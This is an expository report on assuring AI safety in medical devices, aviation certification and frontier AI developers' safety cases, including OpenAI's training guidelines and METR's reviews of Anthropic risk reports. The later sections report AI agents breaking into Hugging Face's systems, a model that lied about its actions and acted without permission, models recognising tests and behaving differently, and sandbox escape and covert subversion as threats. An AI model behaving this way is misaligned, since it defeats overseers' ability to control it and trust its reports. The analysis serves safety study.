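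The plan also has to specify what happens when a version fails. A version that misses 10% of serious symptoms has about a 4% chance of passing this test by luck. If the maker could keep retraining and retesting on the same calls until a version passed, it would eventually release a bad one. Using fresh test calls after each failure and limiting the number of attempts would both reduce this risk.

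Under DCB0129 a maker should manage the risks of product changes, and under DCB0160 the user should consider updates, but an outside regulator doesn't usually agree beforehand what test a change must pass. Aftab's requirements for Hinata, to retrain at least quarterly or when live accuracy falls by more than 3%, could form part of such an agreement, but they would still need a test for the retrained version to pass. Replacing a rule-based conversation with a language model that answers patients' questions would be much harder to approve in advance, because it would change what the product does.

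### Generative AI under the same device rules

Both regulators start from a product's intended purpose. The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted for or directed towards a medical purpose probably is one. A company that sells a general chatbot can therefore fall outside device law even when patients use the chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. If a hospital built the same model into a triage service, it would probably count as a medical device.

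The MHRA has used the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that began in 2024, to study the harder questions. In the sandbox, makers and officials examine real products together before settling how the rules should apply. One early participant used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines, which let officials look at how to detect and reduce invented answers. Taking part does not mean that a product is approved. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

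The FDA asked its digital health advisers about generative AI devices in November 2024 and about products for mental health a year later. Its existing regulatory tools suit some of these products better than others. A maker can specify in advance how it will retrain a model that recognises five symptoms, but would struggle to do so for an agent that can order tests, change appointments and choose its own next step, because a new tool or permission may create hazards that the original application did not cover. The maker could limit the approved actions and submit a new application for each added permission, but this would slow updates.

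## Aviation: certifying learned functions and AI tools that write software

Dora reached British patients on its maker's own declaration because it is a low-risk device, but an aviation authority must approve airliner software before it is used. The authority's rules depend on engineers being able to explain why every line of code is there. A learned function, such as a neural network that helps pilots avoid a collision, has no lines of code that describe its behaviour. An AI coding agent writes ordinary code, but nobody can trace how it arrived at that code.

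### The ordinary route

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA that its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. They assign each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet, such as showing that the code matches the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
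|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision, each shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, or some injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

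The standard sets no permitted failure rate for software. A catastrophic failure of an airliner system should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/n bound, showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Developers instead show that they worked with enough care. Nobody has proved that meeting the 71 objectives limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours, so the case for the method rests mostly on its record in service.

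Much of that care goes into tracing requirements through to code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots before they land with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into a software requirement to sound a horn below 500 feet unless the wheels are locked down or the pilot has muted the horn. They write a more detailed requirement for each calculation, then the code, then the tests. At Level A, four tests can cover the decision to sound the horn. In one, all three conditions for the horn hold and it sounds. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the horn stays silent.

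Tracing can't reveal that a requirement is wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was faulty and the design allowed the software to act on that sensor alone.

### Who signs in aviation

A company applying for approval of a new aircraft design in the United States must certify to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it has complied with the applicable requirements. In Europe, the applicant declares to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it has demonstrated compliance and has found no feature that may make the product unsafe. The second statement is closer to the top claim of a safety case. Neither declaration includes an argument that compliance makes the aircraft safe enough, or names someone who accepts the residual risk.

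Other people sign the supporting findings. In European design organisations, compliance verification engineers check and sign documents that colleagues wrote. The FAA delegates some of its work to designated engineering representatives, who sign a form stating that particular data comply with particular rules. A representative might sign for the horn's software without judging the wings. Large manufacturers can hold a delegation that covers a whole unit of their staff.

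These delegates act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the system and made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with delegates' work.

### Why a neural network slips through the old checks

The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. A single test image can execute every statement in it, which satisfies the Level C coverage rule but reveals almost nothing about how the network will treat other images. The weights, which are numbers set by training, determine that behaviour. An FAA (2024) briefing says it is "difficult to establish traceability to low-level requirements" for machine learning.

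Errors are another source of conflict. When the horn fails to sound, engineers look for a bug and fix it, but a network that recognises 99% of runway signs may have no bug that explains the other 1%. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning, treats safety in this field as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. It also says that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. The safety assessment for the whole aircraft must then deal with the remaining errors.

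### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the missing trace with "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware.

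1. Engineers specify the task and the operating conditions, such as locating the runway's edges to within a stated error, in daylight, from three miles out.
2. They write requirements for the data, covering airports, sun angles, weather and the accuracy of labels, and keep some images for testing.
3. They train the model and check it against the requirements.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store its weights less precisely.
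5. They test the converted model on that computer, and someone independent checks the data and the learning process.

SMIRK's developers linked model requirements to data requirements in much the same way under AMLAS, but they never had to move the network to a vehicle's computer. That move can change the network's answers, because a small rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied outputs.

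### What a generalisation bound can promise

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the examples it has seen. One simple version assumes n independent examples and a training process that could produce at most H different models. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate is then no higher than:

training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A small network with 21,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 672,000 different forms, so ln H is about 466,000. With 54,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the formula adds 208 percentage points to the training error. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound is useless. Tighter formulas exist, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such bounds are usually too loose for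 large networks.

Testing one finished model on 54,000 fresh examples is far more informative, because H is then 1 and the same formula adds only about half a percentage point. A landing system may need a much smaller margin than that. Showing that it misplaces the runway no more than once in 100,000 approaches would take about 300,000 independent approaches without an error.

In MLEAP, a two-year EASA research project, Airbus Protect and two French partners looked for practical ways to demonstrate that a machine-learning model generalises and is robust, and that its data is complete. EASA has published the project's final report.

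### Explanations and levels of human authority

EASA also wants AI systems to be explainable, to an extent that suits the situation. A pilot told to turn left to avoid another aircraft needs to see where that aircraft is, and has no time to study the network's reasoning. An accident investigator needs a record of the inputs and the exact model version to rerun the calculation. A convincing explanation can still misdescribe what the network did, so explanations can supplement testing but not replace it.

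In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by its relationship to the human user. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| AI level | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Cleaning up recorded sensor data |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggesting a turn to avoid another aircraft |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Making the turn while the pilot watches |
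| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone with nobody on board |

These levels are separate from the DO-178C levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system could still advise a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft. Pilots train to start responding to a collision advisory within about five seconds, which leaves little time to work out that it is wrong. EASA says simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

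### What the rules cover at the end of 2026

The current guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service. EASA's concept paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers only models whose training ends before approval, as does the joint American and European draft standard. If an aircraft's model updated its weights after each landing, the aircraft would soon be flying with software that no authority had examined.

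European applicants still have only guidance and proposals, not finished AI rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA says respond to the EU AI Act's requirements. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still presenting NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

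Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. The draft also splits the generalisation objective in two, as Christensen and colleagues note, so developers would estimate generalisation before training and check it afterwards.

The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is narrower. Its August 2025 draft covers supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and only for functions up to Level C, so a company with a Level A or B function could not rely on the first edition. The draft also excludes information security and human factors. Reviewers in the first American ballot sent about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but Christensen and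 colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August 2026, so it probably missed the date.

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its 2024 roadmap favours existing regulations and small steps, and FAA (2024) slides list "Do NOT Personify AI" among the guiding principles. That instruction helps keep responsibility with the applicant.

According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), EASA starts from standards while the FAA starts from applications. The FAA handles new questions through issue papers, which record how one project will meet the rules. This lets an applicant with a modest product start sooner, but other companies may learn little from the result. AVweb (2026) reports that the two agencies have agreed to harmonise approval routes for advanced aviation technologies.

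### A collision-avoidance network worked through

Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, provide an unusually complete example. ACAS X is a new family of systems that tell pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. Even a heavily reduced table for drones needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space.

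The researchers used two simplified, open-source versions, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The turning system has 40 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and one of eight values for the time until the aircraft are closest. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, and outputs advice to take no action or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

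The main requirement is that the system must give the same advice as the table at every point in it. Each turning network has 53,792 points to reproduce (32 distances × 41 bearings × 41 headings), or about 2.15 million across the 40 networks. The climbing system has about 36.5 million.

The researchers trained the networks on every point in the table and then tested them on the same points. The networks are meant to memorise the table, which is finite, so the developers can check all of it. Testing a model on its training data would normally be a serious mistake, because the model can memorise that data and fail on anything new.

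| | Turning system | Climbing system |
|---|---|---|
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number they got wrong | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |
| Average time per answer on an ordinary processor | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.05 milliseconds |

The network is 99.65% accurate but gives the wrong advice in 7,500 situations. The researchers stored the right answer for each of these in a second, smaller table, and they call the combination of network and table a Safety Net. The software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there, so the combined system matches the original table at every point.

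This satisfies the generalisation objective without a statistical bound, because it checks every point in the table. It also verifies the trained model against its requirements in full. The published timings come from a desktop workstation, but the second V requires evidence from the aircraft's own hardware. Repeating the check there would not take long. All 36.5 million climbing points take about half an hour on the workstation, and would take about two days on a computer a hundred times slower.

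The researchers acknowledge a large gap in the guarantee. Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a table point, so the software rounds to the nearest one. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that puts the other aircraft nearly 1,600 feet to one side of its true position. Safety studies usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The original tables were less prone to rounding errors because their software blended the values of neighbouring points.

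In an earlier project, Mathieu Damour and colleagues used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for a whole region of inputs. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and stored a correction wherever they could not prove that the network's advice was acceptable throughout the box. The proofs cover the space between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Extending such proofs to the newer system would address its weakest assumption.

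The stored corrections may also take up too much space in a full system. The turning system assumes both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, while the full standard allows speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion points for each part of a full drone system. At the same error rate and storage per correction, one part would need roughly 880 megabytes, more than the whole flight computer has. A more compact format could cut that by about 90%, but the system has many parts, and the network might make more errors on a harder problem.

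Both projects also treat the table as correct. If its designers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, a perfect copy would reproduce the mistake. Most learned functions have no table to copy. No finite list contains every image of a runway, so this argument does not work for a vision system, and its assurance case has to rely on data, testing and safeguards around the network.

Christensen and colleagues say that wrong advice could be catastrophic, which would put this function above Level C and outside the first edition of the draft joint standard. A function that engineers can check completely may therefore have to wait for later guidance, while functions that are harder to check can use the new standard if their failures are less serious.

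### An AI coding agent as a tool

AI can also affect an aircraft without being installed on it. A coding agent that writes the landing-gear horn's software is a development tool, like a compiler or a test program. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard requires. Qualification means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify tools at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

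| Use of the agent on Level A software, without full verification of its output | Danger | Tool level |
|---|---|---|
| It writes code that goes into the aircraft | It adds an error | TQL-1 |
| It checks code, and the company drops a different check as a result | It misses an error that the other check might have caught | TQL-4 |
| It does one required check | It misses an error | TQL-5 |

EASA applied the same idea to AI tools in its September 2026 paper. EASA says that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers tools used by approved organisations, and EASA leaves the details to each area of aviation. The paper does not explain how to qualify a language model.

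#### Verifying everything the agent writes

The simpler option is to treat the agent's code as an unreliable draft. Engineers review it against the requirements, trace each line, run the tests and measure coverage, as they would for code written by a person. The agent needs no qualification because the company still performs every check.

The difficulty is keeping the checks independent. Suppose the requirement says "below 500 feet" and means height above the ground, but the agent reads it as height above sea level and writes both the code and the tests that way. The tests all pass and cover every line of code. At an airport 1,000 feet above sea level, the horn would never sound. A person who wrote the tests from the requirement, without seeing the agent's code, would have a much better chance of finding the error.

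Reviewing is also slow. If an engineer can properly review 150 lines an hour, 3,000 lines take 20 hours, so the agent may save much less time than its writing speed suggests. A company that skims the code instead has reduced a required activity and can no longer use this option.

Conventional tools can do some of the checking. A company could ask the agent for code together with a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification, and use a small program to check the proof. The company would qualify the checker, whose rules engineers can write down and test. However often the agent made mistakes, the checker would reject a bad proof. Somebody would still have to check that the formal specification meant height above the ground.

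#### Qualifying the agent itself

Companies have qualified code generators at TQL-1, including SCADE Suite KCG, which translates diagrams in a precisely defined language into C code. The developers can specify the correct translation for each diagram, trace that specification to the generator's own code and test it. The work resembles certifying Level A software.

There is almost no basis for approving a language model as a tool for writing aircraft software. Its input is ordinary English, so nobody can list every valid request and the right response to each. Like those of a learned function on the aircraft, its weights can't be traced to requirements, and it has billions of them, compared with about 21,000 in the turning network. The same request may produce different code on different days. The airframe maker would also need records of how the model was built, which a commercial AI developer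 may refuse to supply. Each new version would have to be assessed again.

Testing cannot fill the gap. Even if a tool completes 10,000 programming tasks without a failure, a failure rate of 0.03% is still plausible under the 3/n bound, and the next project's tasks may be different. Learning assurance does not help much either, because the draft standard only goes up to Level C and covers functions in aircraft and air traffic systems.

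TQL-5 looks more achievable because the user mainly has to show that the tool meets its stated operational requirements, without much evidence about its internal design. For example, an agent's only job might be to find places where code mixes feet with metres. Even if it found all 300 errors planted in a test, its true miss rate could still be 1%. A conventional program that checks the units of every variable could do the same job completely, so a company seems to have little reason to qualify a language model for a task narrow enough to specify this well.

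EASA included large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. Verifying the output is currently the only option with a clear method.

### How carmakers decide how far to trust a tool

Car manufacturers follow a different procedure, from ISO 26262. They ask whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault or hide one, and how likely they are to prevent or detect that error. A lookup table combines the two answers into a tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. Despite the name, a TCL3 tool needs the most evidence.

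Suppose an agent writes the code that decides how hard a car brakes. An error by the agent could introduce a fault, so the tool has an impact. The three rows below differ only in what the company does with the code.

| What happens to the agent's code | Confidence that the company will catch an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers review it all and test it against independently written requirements | High | TCL1: no qualification |
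| Engineers run a limited set of tests | Medium | TCL2: qualification |
| Engineers read the agent's summary and release the code | Low | TCL3: qualification with the strongest methods |

The first row gives the same result as the aviation rules, because full verification removes the need to qualify the agent. The two approaches differ in the middle row, where an aviation company asks whether it has given up a required check, while a carmaker has to judge how good its remaining checks are. ISO 26262 attaches no percentages to "high", "medium" and "low", so a company might call 95% detection "high" even though five out of every 100 errors the agent put into the braking code would still reach the car.

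For the most safety-critical functions at TCL3, the standard particularly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. Both raise the same problems as qualifying a language model under DO-330. The standard also lists confidence from past use, but that evidence has to come from a comparable version of the tool doing comparable work.

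## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety arguments for the developers' own models

An aircraft maker that wanted to qualify an AI coding agent would need records that only the model's developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish safety arguments about their own most capable models, known as frontier models. These arguments cover harms that a model might cause by itself or help someone else cause, such as breaking into other companies' computers or speeding up dangerous research. OpenAI wants to write safety cases for training, while Anthropic writes risk reports, which estimate how much danger its models pose.

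### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response included *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September. OpenAI now believes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

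The guidelines do not cover deploying a model, inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). For training, the technical argument has three parts.

- Alignment training should make the model act as its developers intend. Staff and AI agents look for training tasks that the model could win by cheating, and the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the test environment. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
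- Containment should keep the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. OpenAI attacks its own sandboxes with partly trained versions of its models, and stores the record of each agent's actions where nobody can edit it.
- Monitoring should catch misbehaviour that gets past the first two. The monitors need high recall, meaning that they miss few real cases, and they alert a person on call.

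The payment agent's case had a similar structure, but OpenAI has to contain a model that may be good at finding security holes.

The guidelines also require another team member to look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk separately in a dissenting report, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Auditors should get enough access to check that the case is valid, and internal oversight bodies can read it.

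The dissenting report is a promising idea because it gives someone the job of finding awkward defeaters. It resembles the "risk case" that some AI researchers want to read alongside a safety case. However, the dissenter is still a colleague of the authors and may need their help to understand the data.

Separate vetoes are also better than a majority vote, provided the leaders review the evidence separately. Suppose each of three leaders would notice a particular flaw half the time. At least one would notice it 87.5% of the time if they worked independently, but might do so only 50% of the time if all three relied on the same summary. The Nimrod signatures show how easily people assume that someone else has read the reports.

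### What stops a run

A veto can stop a training run, and a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run when someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability.

The time limits matter because agents work quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI adopted in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems flagging a concern. If the alert suggested that an agent had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the first flag, long enough to take 1,800 actions at one every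 two seconds. The sandbox has to contain the agent for at least that hour without relying on monitoring.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines "a good aspirational list" but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He suggests treating any attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. This would also give OpenAI much more data, because blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones, just as hard braking is more common than crashes. A worsening trend would then show up sooner.

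### What is in force and what is still a promise

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes several measures as already in use. Others are guidelines or proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet access | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | In force, according to OpenAI |
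| A safety review before a model moves to the next stage | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Safety cases | OpenAI says it has introduced them; in September it was still working on the framework |
| Dissenting reports, vetoes and auditors' access | Guidelines that OpenAI was still putting into practice in September |
| Assessments by outside organisations | OpenAI signed the first agreements in November; reports are to follow |
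| Proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, for every developer | A proposal |

The entry on safety cases is the hardest to interpret, because "introduced" could mean that every frontier run now has a finished case or only that one team has drafted one. OpenAI also says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions reach either body.

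There is better evidence that test results can change what OpenAI does. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the decision was about release, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will judge a safety case for training.

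The proposal in the last row came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold, unless the other tests detected the change. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the rule.

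### The outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
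- Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the confidentiality rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. This is better than Edge Case's review of Aurora, from which the public saw only a press release.

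OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If an assessor wanted to ask night-shift staff whether they ignore alerts, OpenAI could offer their manager instead. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones and thezvi conclude that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

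Anthropic has a deal with METR that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic excludes some categories of information that it considers too likely to leak, such as the designs of its models.

Greater access gives assessors more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An aviation authority would ask whether a tool that performs a required check might miss an error, and assessors who use AI agents need to answer the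 same question.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Its 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the pilot report's main claim that two Claude models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

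The later reports cover more kinds of risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report identifies how each type of harm could happen and which models are concerned. It then describes those models' capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and judges the overall risk for each type. It also looks ahead and makes recommendations for the whole industry.

A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, but Anthropic could in principle conclude in a risk report that the risk is high. Someone still has to decide whether to go ahead. The October 2024 version of the policy gave the final judgement on a model's dangerous capabilities to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so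 for the August edition, which covers events only up to 15 July.

### The steps that METR disputed

METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models pose very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology.
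2. Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and modest improvements to its tools would not change that within three months.
3. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

The main evidence for step 2 was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on it because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates each objection to the argument as minor, significant or critical, and it found no critical issues.

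| What Anthropic relied on | METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI research as an early indicator for other fields | Probably right, but Anthropic should argue for it with evidence from those fields | Significant |
| Full automation as the danger point | AI could speed up research enormously while people still set its direction | Significant |
| Answers about replacing a junior researcher | The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50% | Significant |
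| Employees' judgement of what AI can do | People judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| Follow-up messages to five employees whose first answers implied more risk | The messages might have pushed them towards safer answers | Minor |
| The wording of the survey | Its heading asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | Minor |
| 16 responses | The sample is small | Minor |

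The third objection is the most damaging. Suppose all 16 employees privately thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months. All of them would have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought it likely, even though 40% is far from "very low". The argument fails at this step even if every employee answered honestly and judged the model perfectly, and even if Anthropic had surveyed 1,600 people. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in a percentage.

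The fourth objection comes from METR's own research. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. The same error in the survey would overstate the model's abilities, though such answers can be wrong in either direction.

METR's original review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one (METR, 2026). Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees it followed up with had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and left the point out of the updated review.

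Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based that judgement largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

So the conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was inadequate. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. This kind of evidence will also be missing for a model a company uses only internally, because outsiders cannot report what it does. METR's review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

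A weakness of the review process was that Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and allowed METR to tell people that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the same model, found the evidence "generally clearly represented", so the problems with the survey may not be typical of Anthropic's reporting.

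### The main kinds of argument

Both companies draw on a small number of arguments, which need different evidence.

| Argument | Typical evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability to do the harm | Tests of dangerous skills, attempts by experts, surveys of users | Better prompts or tools that let the model do more |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Attacks on the sandbox, planted misbehaviour for the monitors to find | An attack that nobody tried, or one fault that disables several safeguards |
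| The model is trustworthy and would not try | Behaviour in tests and in use, training records, analysis of its internal workings | Behaviour that changes when nobody is testing |

The simplest argument is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model cannot write working attack software even with expert help, how it tends to behave and how good the sandbox is hardly matter for that risk. But when a model fails a capability test, the result shows only that these testers could not get it to succeed with these tools. The argument also becomes harder to sustain with each new generation of models, and Anthropic's reliance on a survey was an early sign of this.

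Arguments about safeguards can rely on ordinary engineering methods. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should not be able to reach. Even if thousands of attempts fail, a long training run could give a model far more opportunities than the testers had. The company therefore also needs evidence about the design. For example, an engineer can inspect the training cluster to confirm that it has no route to the internet.

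One cause can defeat two safeguards, as with the payment agent and its check. If the monitoring software runs on the computers that an escaping agent takes over, the software could fail almost as often as the sandbox does.

Arguments for trustworthiness are the most ambitious. Apollo will examine one that consists of four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers.
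- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The training records matter because a model might have learned to subvert its developers without having had the chance to do so in tests. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion is weak evidence that there was none if monitors cannot detect it.

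Other arguments assume that the model may be untrustworthy and rely on people and other AI systems to oversee it.

OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment and other controls become more important as a model gains wider access. This is reasonable, because a completely isolated model cannot be useful. But it means the safety case relies more on its least certain argument when the model reaches the public.

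### Why recognising a test matters

Frontier models sometimes recognise that a task is a test. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has warned that the latest models may aim to score well on alignment tests and then behave quite differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model passes n independent tests and recognises a share r of them. In the worst case it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so those results provide no information about its behaviour elsewhere. Only (1 − r) × n tests count, and the 3/n bound becomes:

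3 / ((1 − r) × n)

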